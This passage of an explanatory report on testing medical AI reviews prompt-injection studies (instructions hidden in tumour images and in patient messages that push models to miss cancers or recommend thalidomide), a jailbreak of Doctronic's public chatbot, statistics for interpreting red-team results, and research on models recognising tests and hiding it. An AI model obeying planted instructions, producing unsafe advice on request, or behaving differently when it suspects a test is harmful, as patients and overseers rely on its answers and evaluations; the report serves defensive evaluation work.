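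For 81 of the prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate response and at least one newer version did not. Some of these differences may be due to chance, and all four versions are now obsolete. But the result probably still matters, because it means a hospital can't assume that an upgrade will get everything right that the previous version did.

The US Defense Department ran a larger exercise but published much less about it. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare* (2025), more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They used fictional patients in realistic situations, so the exercise again mainly concerns honest error. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) names the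 technology nonprofit Humane Intelligence as the organiser. Participants reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, including some related to patients' demographics.

The 800 findings can't be converted into a failure rate, because the department did not say how many messages the participants sent. If each of 200 people sent 20 messages, there would be one finding for every five messages, but if each sent 200, there would be one for every fifty. The department hid the models' names from the participants to prevent bias and did not release them afterward, so a hospital can't use the result to choose or reject a product. The department planned to turn the findings into test sets for future vendors, which may be more useful than the count.

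The brain cancer letter from the ChatGPT exercise is an example of a model complying with a flawed request. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* reports that models overwhelmingly complied with illogical medical requests, even when they had the knowledge to identify the mistake. Further training made them better at objecting. This finding makes the hydroxyzine and hydralazine test more important for the refill assistant, because a model may be able to distinguish the two drugs and still draft a refill for the wrong one because the patient asked for it.

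### Planted text in images and messages

Third-party attacks on medical AI are older than chatbots. In 2019, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues warned in *Science* that calculated noise, invisible to a person, could make an image classifier mistake a harmless mole for a cancer. They pointed to insurance fraud as a possible motive. Such attacks usually required mathematical skill and some knowledge of the classifier. Models that read both images and text have made attacks much easier, because an attacker can write an instruction on the picture.

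*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes 594 attacks on four bare models from 2024. The attacks used images from 18 patients, all showing a confirmed cancer, and placed an instruction to report a healthy organ in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the image before it.

| Model | Cancers missed without the attack | Cancers missed with the attack |
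|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Tiny or faint lettering worked about as well as large print on GPT-4o and Reka Core, so an attack might succeed without a radiologist noticing the instruction. Faint lettering was much less effective on the two Claude models. The researchers tried two defences, an appeal to ethical behaviour and a second copy of the model as a supervisor. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly benefited, with the appeal to ethics reducing successful attacks from 65 to 28 per cent.

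The models missed between 17 and 41 per cent of obvious tumours without any attack, so no hospital should have relied on them to find cancer. The study included no healthy patients, so it can't show how often the models raised false alarms. Its lasting lesson is that an attack could arrive in an image from outside the hospital. Hospitals regularly receive such images, sometimes on a disc that the patient carries in, and any text on them reaches the model along with the picture.

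Models that give written medical advice are also vulnerable to prompt injection. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, staged 216 conversations between a simulated patient and three small commercial models in 12 clinical scenarios. In half of the conversations, software secretly added instructions to one of the patient's messages. Some steered the model towards an unsuitable remedy, and others supplied invented research in favour of a dangerous drug. The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4 per cent) and in 4 of the 108 conversations without added instructions.

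In the opioid scenarios, the models were still giving the bad advice two turns after the attack in 18 of 36 conversations. They also gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice at the same point in 10 of 36 conversations with no attack. This comparison showed that the attack was responsible for only part of the problem.

In October 2025 the team tested a refined attack on three of the strongest models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attack tried to get each model to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. It succeeded in 14 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from the same company as Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused all three attempts in the main experiment, though against a different version of the attack. The three newer models are the most recent in any of the injection studies, but they too have successors,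 and five runs per model in one scenario can't give a reliable success rate.

This second attack assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser had changed the message on its way to the model. An attacker with that much control could alter the answer on the patient's screen without involving the model. The result is still a fair measure of how the models treat planted text. It matters more for routes such as the refill assistant's clinic letters, where an outsider can get text to the model but cannot alter the screen.

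### Why the failure rates differ

The headline figures look contradictory until one asks what each of them counts.

| Study | Target | Main kind of misuse | Headline result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* | Bare models | Honest error | 94% failed (robustness) | Questions first answered correctly that failed within five rounds |
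| Feier and colleagues | Bare models | Honest error | Scores of 0.791 to 0.984 | Average quality of answers to single messages |
| Ding and colleagues | Their own bare model | Use outside the purpose; manipulation | Risk of 1.10, down from 1.33 | Average score from AI graders |
| Chang and colleagues | General chatbot | Honest error | 20.1% inappropriate | All responses to prompts that the testers wrote |
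| DefenseScoop | Unnamed models | Honest error | Over 800 findings | Reports from participants, out of an unknown number of messages |
| Clusmann and colleagues | Bare models | Third-party attack | 57 to 92% of cancers missed | Attacked images, all showing cancer |
| Lee, Jun and colleagues | Bare models | Third-party attack | 94.4% succeeded | Attacked conversations with an unsafe main recommendation |

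The first two studies both tested GPT-4o. It averaged 0.948 in the study by Feier and colleagues, while the proprietary models in the dynamic study failed on an average of 87 per cent of the altered exam questions. Both results can be true because a model can answer most awkward messages well and still fail against an opponent that keeps changing its approach until something works.

The choice of prompts has just as large an effect. The dynamic study took the 131 prompts in its hallucination test from Chang and colleagues' exercise, but kept only those on which the older models had failed. This largely explains why the dynamic study reports 74 per cent and Chang and colleagues report 20. Because the prompts overlap, the two studies don't independently confirm each other on hallucination.

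The studies disagree more seriously about AI graders. In the dynamic study, the graders agreed with doctors on 93 per cent of privacy cases and 96 per cent of the HealthBench criteria, whereas Feier and colleagues' reviewers found clinically important mistakes. Much of the difference is probably due to the tasks, since it is easier to decide whether an answer reveals a name or mentions the emergency department than to judge its overall quality. A developer that uses an AI grader should therefore give it narrow questions, and have clinicians read the answers where a missing step could be fatal.

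The studies agree more on other points. Planted instructions worked on every model attacked in the two injection studies, though not every time. Medical training did not reliably make a model harder to mislead. HuatuoGPT-o1, an open medical model, failed every privacy scenario under attack in the dynamic study and had the worst risk score of the twelve models that Ding and colleagues compared. Good exam results did not protect models either, which is a reason to give them little weight when a developer offers them as evidence of safety.

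The realism of the attacks is still disputed. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a scoping review of this question, records whether clinicians helped to design or assess each test. The dynamic study defends even its logic puzzles, on the grounds that a model that fails them has memorised medicine without understanding it. Even if that is true, a hospital needs to know how a system handles its own patients' messages, so a low pass rate on reversed exam questions is a reason to test the product further rather than reject it.

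The largest gap is in testing finished medical products against deliberate manipulation. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026) describes jailbreaking, in which users get around a model's safeguards with role-play, fiction or unusual wording. None of the studies in the table tried to jailbreak a medical product with its filters and human checks in place. The best-known exception is an attack on the chatbot of Doctronic, a company involved in renewing prescriptions in Utah. The studies above give the refill assistant's developer no evidence about how it would handle a patient who lies to get opioids early.

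### From a harmful answer to a harmed patient

These studies measured only whether a model produced a harmful answer, not what happened to patients afterwards. An answer injures a patient only if someone believes it and acts on it, no one intervenes, and the action does damage. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often people catch errors, how much people come to over-rely on the model, or what happens to patients. Lee, Jun and colleagues list the absence of clinicians from their experiments as a limitation.

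The harm from a model's bad medical advice depends on how easily a patient can get the treatment, as well as how dangerous it is. A pregnant woman can't easily obtain thalidomide, because a doctor and a pharmacist would normally have to approve it. Anyone can buy red ginseng, and a patient with high blood pressure could start taking it the same day in place of proper treatment. The researchers rated the ginseng scenario as only moderately harmful, but the attacks succeeded in all 45 conversations, and in 41 of them the model was still recommending ginseng two turns later.

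The missing evidence could also make the systems look safer than they are. Testers notice a wrong dose at once, but a patient who receives slightly worse advice for months may never connect its effects with the chatbot. People may also check less carefully as they get used to a system that is usually right. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that human experts double-check critical decisions, but they did not test whether radiologists would catch the tumours the models missed.

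A hospital can measure part of this without putting anyone at risk by mixing drafts with known errors into a practice queue, letting pharmacists work through it at their normal pace, and counting how many errors they approve. The published studies contain plenty of realistic errors to use, but they don't measure how many a pharmacist would catch.

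## Interpreting a pass or a failure

One reproducible failure proves that a weakness exists, but no number of passes can rule one out, because the next attempt may succeed. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get an early opioid refill from the refill assistant, each with a different false claim about a doctor's consent, and no dangerous draft reaches the pharmacist. The hospital still cannot conclude that the assistant resists this kind of lie. If attempt 301 produces a dangerous draft, and does so again when the testers repeat it, they have shown that the assistant does not.

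Passes are still good evidence about how often a system fails. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats this as a separate question from whether the system can fail at all. Kaur works for the research arm of APIsec, a security company. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a system fails in 1 per cent of attempts or 0.5 per cent. In 520 attempts, the worse system should fail about five times and the better one two or three times. A clean result is then about 14 times as likely from the better system. A single failure is also more likely from the better system, by a factor of about seven, because the worse one should have failed more often. But that failure also proves that the system can produce the harm. Whether one failure in 520 attempts counts for or against the system therefore depends on whether the hospital can tolerate that harm even occasionally.

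### The rule of three

A short calculation shows how much a clean result rules out. Let p be the chance that the system fails on any one attempt, and suppose that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others. Then:

chance of n clean trials in a row = (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

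upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, because a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of such tests. The 1 per cent figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the likely rate.

Drug regulators have long used this rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, they require it when a suspected side effect never appeared in the trials. A hospital may want more than 95 per cent confidence when the failure could kill someone. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that works at any confidence level. At 99 per cent, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, so after 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

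Another medical paper, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For a chatbot, the equivalent question is what share of real failures the graders would have missed. If they catch only 80 per cent, the bound rises to 3/(0.8 × n), or 1.25 per cent after 300 trials.

The bound applies to each attempt, so if 2,000 patients a year falsely claimed a doctor's consent, a rate of 1 per cent would still mean 20 dangerous drafts.

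### Attackers who keep trying

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The table combines this calculation with the rule of three.

| Clean trials in the test | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of success within 100 attempts at that rate |
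|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

A result that is reassuring for patients who ask once can therefore mean very little against a persistent attacker. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk. By the same formula, if the assistant sends a patient to a human after five refused requests, a 1 per cent chance of success per request gives the patient only about a 5 per cent chance overall.

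Real attempts are rarely independent, however. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) planted malicious instructions in the data that an AI agent reads and measured how often the agent carried out five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57 per cent after one attempt and 80 per cent after 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. Some attacks probably worked nearly every time while others hardly ever did, so repeating the less effective ones achieved little.

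Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. If a patient learns from each refusal which part of the story the assistant doubted, the tenth attempt is more likely to succeed than the first, and the formula understates the risk.

### Repeats and rewordings

A clean test result is also weaker evidence when the test conversations are not independent. The plan for the refill assistant allowed 200 conversations for each kind of misuse, with ten wordings run 20 times each. If the assistant responds to a wording in much the same way each time, the 19 repeats of that wording add little information.

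In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' results varied across repeated tries and across closely related questions. The questions were easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They wrote 136 sets of four related questions and asked each of 18 models every question six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right four times out of four on all four versions, the average for these five fell to 85.8 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

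If all 16 answers were independent, a model with 97 per cent accuracy would get every one right only 61 per cent of the time. The real figure is higher because wrong answers cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 per cent on a single try and 97.5 per cent when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, so repeating a question exposed almost no new errors. Requiring correct answers to the other three versions of the question as well lowered its score to 92.4 per cent. Among the twelve best models, failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others.

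These rates don't carry over to medicine. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. But the pattern matters for test design because a pass on one wording is weak evidence that a model will pass on a similar one.

Statisticians correct for such clustering by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs per wording and ρ measures how alike the results for one wording are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 conversations count as about 19 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 15 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent. With 100 wordings and two runs of each, 200 conversations would count as about 133 trials, and the bound would be about 2.3 per cent. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation, but clustering certainly raises the bound. Repeats are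 still necessary, because about half of the shortfall that Kelly and colleagues found came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

### What the testers did not try

Even if the trials are independent, the bound covers only the kinds of attempt the testers sampled. Three hundred English conversations about opioids without a failure are no evidence about Spanish, sleeping pills or instructions hidden in clinic letters. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users, and found that the requests resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the messages. Those messages represent only ordinary use. The test requests may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

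An attacker also searches for the attempt that works best rather than picking attempts at random, whereas the rule of three puts a limit only on the average failure rate across the attempts in a test. Fixed test sets are especially misleading because they contain attacks that worked on earlier systems, and a developer can adjust a defence until those particular attacks stop working.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the defences had blocked nearly every attack in their developers' own tests. The adapted attacks, which came from automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Two defences that had let through about 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks let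 through more than 95 per cent of the adapted ones.

CAISI got a similar result with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest known attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks they had not used during development. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the system. A year later NIST, CAISI's parent standards agency, repeated that security tests have to keep changing because attackers do. A clean report can therefore become outdated even if nobody changes the product.

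A defence that failed in these tests may still be useful, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and tested each defence alone. Few patients have such resources, and the refill assistant also has ordinary code and a pharmacist behind the model. But a developer who reports a near-zero success rate for a fixed set of attacks has shown only that the system stops those attacks.

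A clean result from adaptive testers is stronger evidence, provided they would have found a weakness if there had been one. Kaur suggests checking this by having them attack a system with a known weakness. For the refill assistant, the hospital could secretly switch off one safeguard in a test copy and see whether the testers notice. Suppose a team breaks nine out of ten weak systems but only one in ten acceptable ones. If this team fails to break a system, the odds that the system is weak fall by a factor of nine, so a reviewer who had put the probability of weakness at 50 per cent would lower it to 10 per cent. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains, because each message builds on the last.

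### Forecasting rare failures

Some failures are too rare for ordinary tests to show, but a busy system will still produce them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open models. Phi-4, for example, gave a harmful answer to 1 per cent of the requests when asked once. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 27 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6 to 74 per cent.

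Running every request 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so the researchers developed a shortcut based on importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers far more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. For example, if 100 of 500 answers are harmful and each was 2,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, the estimate for the original model is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. A hospital that rents its model cannot alter the activations, but it can ask the supplier for these estimates.

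Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small sample of requests to predict how risky the worst request in a much larger set will be. They first estimate the probability that each sampled request draws out the harmful behaviour. These probabilities may be tiny, but the largest tend to grow predictably as more requests are added. On a suitable logarithmic scale the growth is close to a straight line, so the researchers fit a line to the ten riskiest requests and extend it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings the share was 72 per cent, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

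A factor of ten is a wide margin of error when the harm is an overdose, but a forecast of one in 1,000 is still far more useful than "no failures observed". The method's main weakness is that it assumes future requests will resemble the sample. Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model, which the forecasts don't cover. For the refill assistant, the method therefore suits honest errors, such as confusing hydroxyzine with hydralazine, better than manipulation, because patients who make honest errors aren't changing their requests to get around refusals.

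### Systems that behave differently under test

All these calculations depend on the system behaving the same way in a test as in use. In 2015, car regulators learned that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel engines to recognise the standard laboratory test and run their full emissions controls only during it. On the road, some cars emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The company had not disclosed the software in its applications to the US Environmental Protection Agency, so neither the applications nor the laboratory test exposed it. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. US law already banned such "defeat devices", and the EU added road tests for new types of car from 2017.

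Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers designed to detect emissions tests, a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, probably because its training data contains many exams and descriptions of AI evaluations. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two Anthropic models. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of evaluations, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11 per cent. Reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is therefore becoming a less reliable check.

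A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Some of the studies that Donnelly and colleagues review found that making a model more or less aware of a test changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Another found at most small effects on the answers of open models. Test awareness is therefore a reason for a reviewer to discount good results somewhat, not proof that they are false.

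No one can yet reliably check whether a model has recognised a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* reports that, for all six models studied, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. That doesn't show whether a model recognised a particular prompt as a test. To study this question, Donnelly and colleagues trained a copy of an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then tried three families of tools for reading activations, but none could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

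The same experiment suggests how to make a test harder to recognise. With no hint in its instructions, the trained copy added the sign to 91 per cent of its answers to one set of multiple-choice exam questions, but to only 8 per cent of its answers to messages from real chatbot users. Testers of the refill assistant should therefore write as patients do, with typing errors and missing details, and give the fictional patients plausible records. After release, the hospital can compare the assistant's behaviour on live requests with its behaviour on similar test requests. It should investigate any large difference, though the cause may be ordinary, such as a stricter filter on the test copy.

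### Reading a failure

A few clean reruns do not mean that a failure was a fluke. If the assistant fails on a certain message 1 per cent of the time, there is an 82 per cent chance that 20 reruns will all be clean. It takes about 300 reruns to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure again. A complete log of the original conversation proves that the system can produce the output, unless there was a fault in the test setup. The reruns are mainly useful for estimating how often the hospital should expect the failure, and for giving the developer a baseline for judging a repair.

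The severity of failures can matter more than their frequency. The five tasks behind CAISI's average of 57 per cent ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The agent was much more likely to carry out some of these tasks than others, which can't be seen from the average. For the refill assistant, the report should give a separate failure rate for each level of harm.

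The reviewer then has to find out whether another control would have stopped the harm. If ordinary code blocked the dangerous draft, the report should still include the model's failure. The reviewer should also check whether a similar attack could defeat both the model and the code, as the planted sentence did by changing the medication list along with the draft.

### Judging a fix

A developer can stop a reported failure from recurring without removing the weakness behind it. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A small change to the model's instructions might therefore stop the reported message from working but leave similar messages as dangerous as before. Nasr and colleagues used adapted attacks to break a range of defences, including some that had trained the model on known attacks in the hope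 that it would resist new ones.

Where the developer made the repair is a good first clue to whether it will work against other planted sentences. An instruction added to the model may work against one planted sentence and fail against another, whereas a hard limit in ordinary code does not depend on how the sentence is worded.

For repairs that depend on the model, the developer should not see the retest's new wordings in advance, and at least one tester who knows about the repair should try to get around it. The retest also needs enough trials. If the attack succeeded in 10 of 200 attempts before the repair, a rate of 5 per cent, then 20 further attempts would all fail 36 per cent of the time even if the repair did nothing. By the rule of three, the retest needs about 3/0.05, or 60, attempts without a success to be reasonably sure that the rate has fallen at all.

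Partial improvements are much harder to demonstrate. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 independent attempts on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. A few hundred attempts are therefore not enough to establish a developer's claim that an update halved a rare failure, although the claim may be true.

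## One system under both methods: prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system run by Doctronic, a telehealth company based in New York. Both methods can be studied in this case. The state has published its whole agreement with the company, and a security firm attacked the company's public chatbot in the month of the launch. Doctors have since reviewed renewals for real patients. The firm did not attack the renewal system that the agreement describes, and the dispute that followed was about how much that system and the chatbot have in common.

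### What the state agreed to

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, which waives some rules for a limited trial under agreed conditions. Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the contract the parties signed on 23 and 24 October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

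The state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence when its AI authorises renewals. It also will not discipline a doctor who is the named prescriber on a renewal and relied on the AI without dealing with the patient. Doctronic is exempt from the usual requirement that telehealth providers keep medical records and make them available to patients. Patients keep their right to sue. These exemptions do not cover anything else on Doctronic's website, including the public chatbot.

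The technical part of the agreement is Doctronic's own proposal, which the company must follow. A patient proves her identity through an outside verification service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. Image recognition software reads her name, the drug and the dose. The system checks Surescripts, a national network for prescription records, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose. Next, an AI "health assistant" asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests, and decides whether clinical guidelines support a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a treatment, change one or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a human doctor.

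The proposal doesn't specify what happens if Surescripts has no record of the prescription, in which case the photograph would be the only evidence. It also relies on the patient to report her blood tests. In an August 2026 JAMA Internal Medicine commentary, quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues found nothing in the public materials to show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. They noted that its rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

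**The drug list.** The agreement allows renewals of 192 drugs in nine groups, and Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* now gives the number as 190. The original list includes ketorolac, a painkiller whose US label limits treatment with tablets to five days, although the shortest renewal is 30 days. The entry may mean eye drops, but the list doesn't give the drug's form. The list also includes a headache remedy that contains butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. Federal rules have traditionally exempted this combination from the controls on butalbital itself, so a ban on controlled substances might not exclude it. However, the state's web page on the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, states that the AI will not handle "controlled or addictive substances". The list also includes both hydroxyzine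 and hydralazine, the two drugs that the refill assistant's patient confuses.

**Review by doctors.** Under the proposal, doctors employed by Doctronic review every decision on the first 250 patients before a renewal goes out, and every decision on the next 1,000 after it goes out. They then check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, counts the review of the first 250 patients among the pilot's "meaningful safeguards". The proposal lists what the doctors will measure, such as how often they agree with the AI, but sets no score that the AI must reach before the next phase.

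By April 2026 the requirement had become at least 250 refills in each of the nine drug groups, according to Deseret News (2026). This is an improvement, because under the original wording the AI could have moved to the second phase after 250 patients with high blood pressure or cholesterol and hardly any on blood thinners. But by the rule of three, 250 reviews with no failures in one group would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 1.2 per cent.

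Doctronic must also send the state a monthly report with the numbers of accepted and denied requests, the doctors' agreement rates, complaints, and excerpts from a random sample of cases.

As evidence for its AI, the company cites its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 per cent. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-standing prescription, so the study provides little evidence about the pilot. The Department of Commerce cited more than 99 per cent agreement when describing the AI's prescription recommendations, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). That figure may come from the same study.

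The security clauses would suit almost any medical website. They cover encryption, access controls, audit logs, separate systems for testing and live use, and checks for software tampering. The company must also update its protections as threats change. The agreement doesn't require anyone to test the AI adversarially. The proposal's chapter on safety and testing covers data protection, referral to doctors, the doctors' reviews and automatic monitoring. The monitoring includes a second language model that evaluates every conversation, but the proposal doesn't give figures on how many bad conversations it detects.

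### The attack on the public chatbot

Mindgard, a London security company that sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems, tested Doctronic's public chatbot in January 2026. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) describes the results. The researchers used only conversation to get the chatbot to state that COVID-19 vaccines had been suspended, triple the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin and classify methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, said the chatbot was among the easiest targets he had ever broken. Mindgard has a commercial interest in such findings, but Doctronic did not deny that its chatbot had produced the answers.

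The changes affected only the session in which the researchers made them, so someone who manipulates the chatbot into giving a false dose is mostly misleading himself. The greater risk is that the false information reaches a doctor. Doctronic's public service offers a video visit after the chat, and a busy doctor might trust the medical summary that the system writes, even though, according to Axios, a malicious user could manipulate it.

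Mindgard contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and two days later received an automated message saying the issue was resolved. On 27 January, Mindgard told Doctronic that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish them. The ticket was closed again on 29 January. When Axios published the findings on 4 March, the researchers said the flaws were still there.

The agreement did little to prevent this. It requires Doctronic to tell the state about user complaints and about harm from renewals, but it doesn't mention reports from security researchers, name a person to receive them, or set a deadline for repairs. A hospital that buys a similar product should put a named contact and a repair deadline in the contract.

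### Doctronic's reply

Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Axios that its programmes exclude controlled substances whatever appears in a conversation or a generated note. He also said that a licensed physician reviews every prescription issued through the national service. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026), he called the Utah system "structurally different from what was tested". By his account, it takes medications from the patient's records, renews only what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. A researcher might persuade the chatbot to say it would prescribe something else, he said, but the rest of the code would not carry it out.

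Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, replied that his organisation "would not be able to prove or disprove" that a separate system existed. Mindgard, a London firm, had no easy way to check, because the renewal system serves Utah residents with verified identities.

The state largely sided with the company. The office told MedCity News that it had known about such risks before the pilot began and that independent red teaming was valuable. On its web page it acknowledged the third-party report but concluded that the pilot's guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users" and that hard stops prevented unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs. The conclusion about hard stops answers Mindgard if they work as described, but the one about typical users does not, because attackers are not typical users.

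### Which claims the attack touched

Doctronic's proposal makes several separate claims about safety, and the attack bears on only some of them.

| Claim in the proposal | What the attack showed | What would test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The system never renews controlled substances | Nothing, because the chatbot only wrote about OxyContin | Trying to send a drug that is not on the list |
| It renews only existing prescriptions and does not change them | Nothing, because the attack did not involve the photograph or Surescripts | Altered labels, and missing or conflicting records |
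| The AI assesses patients as a doctor would | A reason for doubt, if the same model asks the questions | Patients whose answers should stop the renewal but who argue for it |
| It passes difficult cases to a doctor | A reason for doubt, on the same condition | The same conversations, counting how many reach a doctor |
| Monitoring software detects inappropriate answers | A reason for doubt, if the same software monitored the public chatbot | Logs showing which attacks the software flagged |
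| Doctors catch errors in the first phase | Nothing, because no doctor took part | Known errors mixed into the doctors' queue |

Pavelle's reply is convincing on the first two claims, provided the code works as he describes, but much weaker on the next two. A list of permitted drugs can keep OxyContin out, but it can't determine whether a patient should still be taking apixaban, a blood thinner on the list. That decision depends on the interview. The proposal calls the interviewer Doctronic's "health assistant", the same term it uses for the public product, and states that the company chose refills partly because they suited the assistant's current capabilities. The two products therefore probably shared a model or much of their design, although the company could have changed either before the launch.

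### A test that would have settled the dispute

Two tests on a copy of the renewal system, with fictional patients and no connection to a real pharmacy, could have settled the dispute.

In the first, testers would assume that an attacker has taken complete control of the model, and replace it with a short script that approves everything, including OxyContin, a doubled dose and a drug that nobody had prescribed. If the surrounding code blocked all of these, Pavelle would be right that nothing said to the chatbot can cause such a renewal. If one got through, Mindgard's concern would be justified, even though Mindgard had tested a different product. The testers should also check where the code gets the correct dose. Comparing against the pharmacy record sets a hard limit, but comparing against the model's own reading of the photograph could repeat the model's mistake, as happened with the refill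 assistant's medication list.

The second test would attack the interview. A patient who takes apixaban would mention a recent bleeding ulcer, then try to persuade the assistant that it doesn't matter. The attack would succeed if the assistant recommended renewal without referring her to a doctor. The patient should disclose the ulcer because a patient who hid it could also deceive a human doctor, so the test would reveal little about the AI. The legitimate twin would be an equally insistent patient with no bleeding. Refusing her could cause harm because stopping apixaban suddenly raises the risk of a stroke.

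The state had the power to order these tests under its existing agreement, which requires Doctronic to follow any additional safeguards the office prescribes. Pavelle told Axios that the company's programmes include "ongoing adversarial testing", so it may already have run something similar. A full test report would have been a much better answer to Mindgard than a description of the design. The state has not mentioned such a report in its public updates.

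### The licensing board objects

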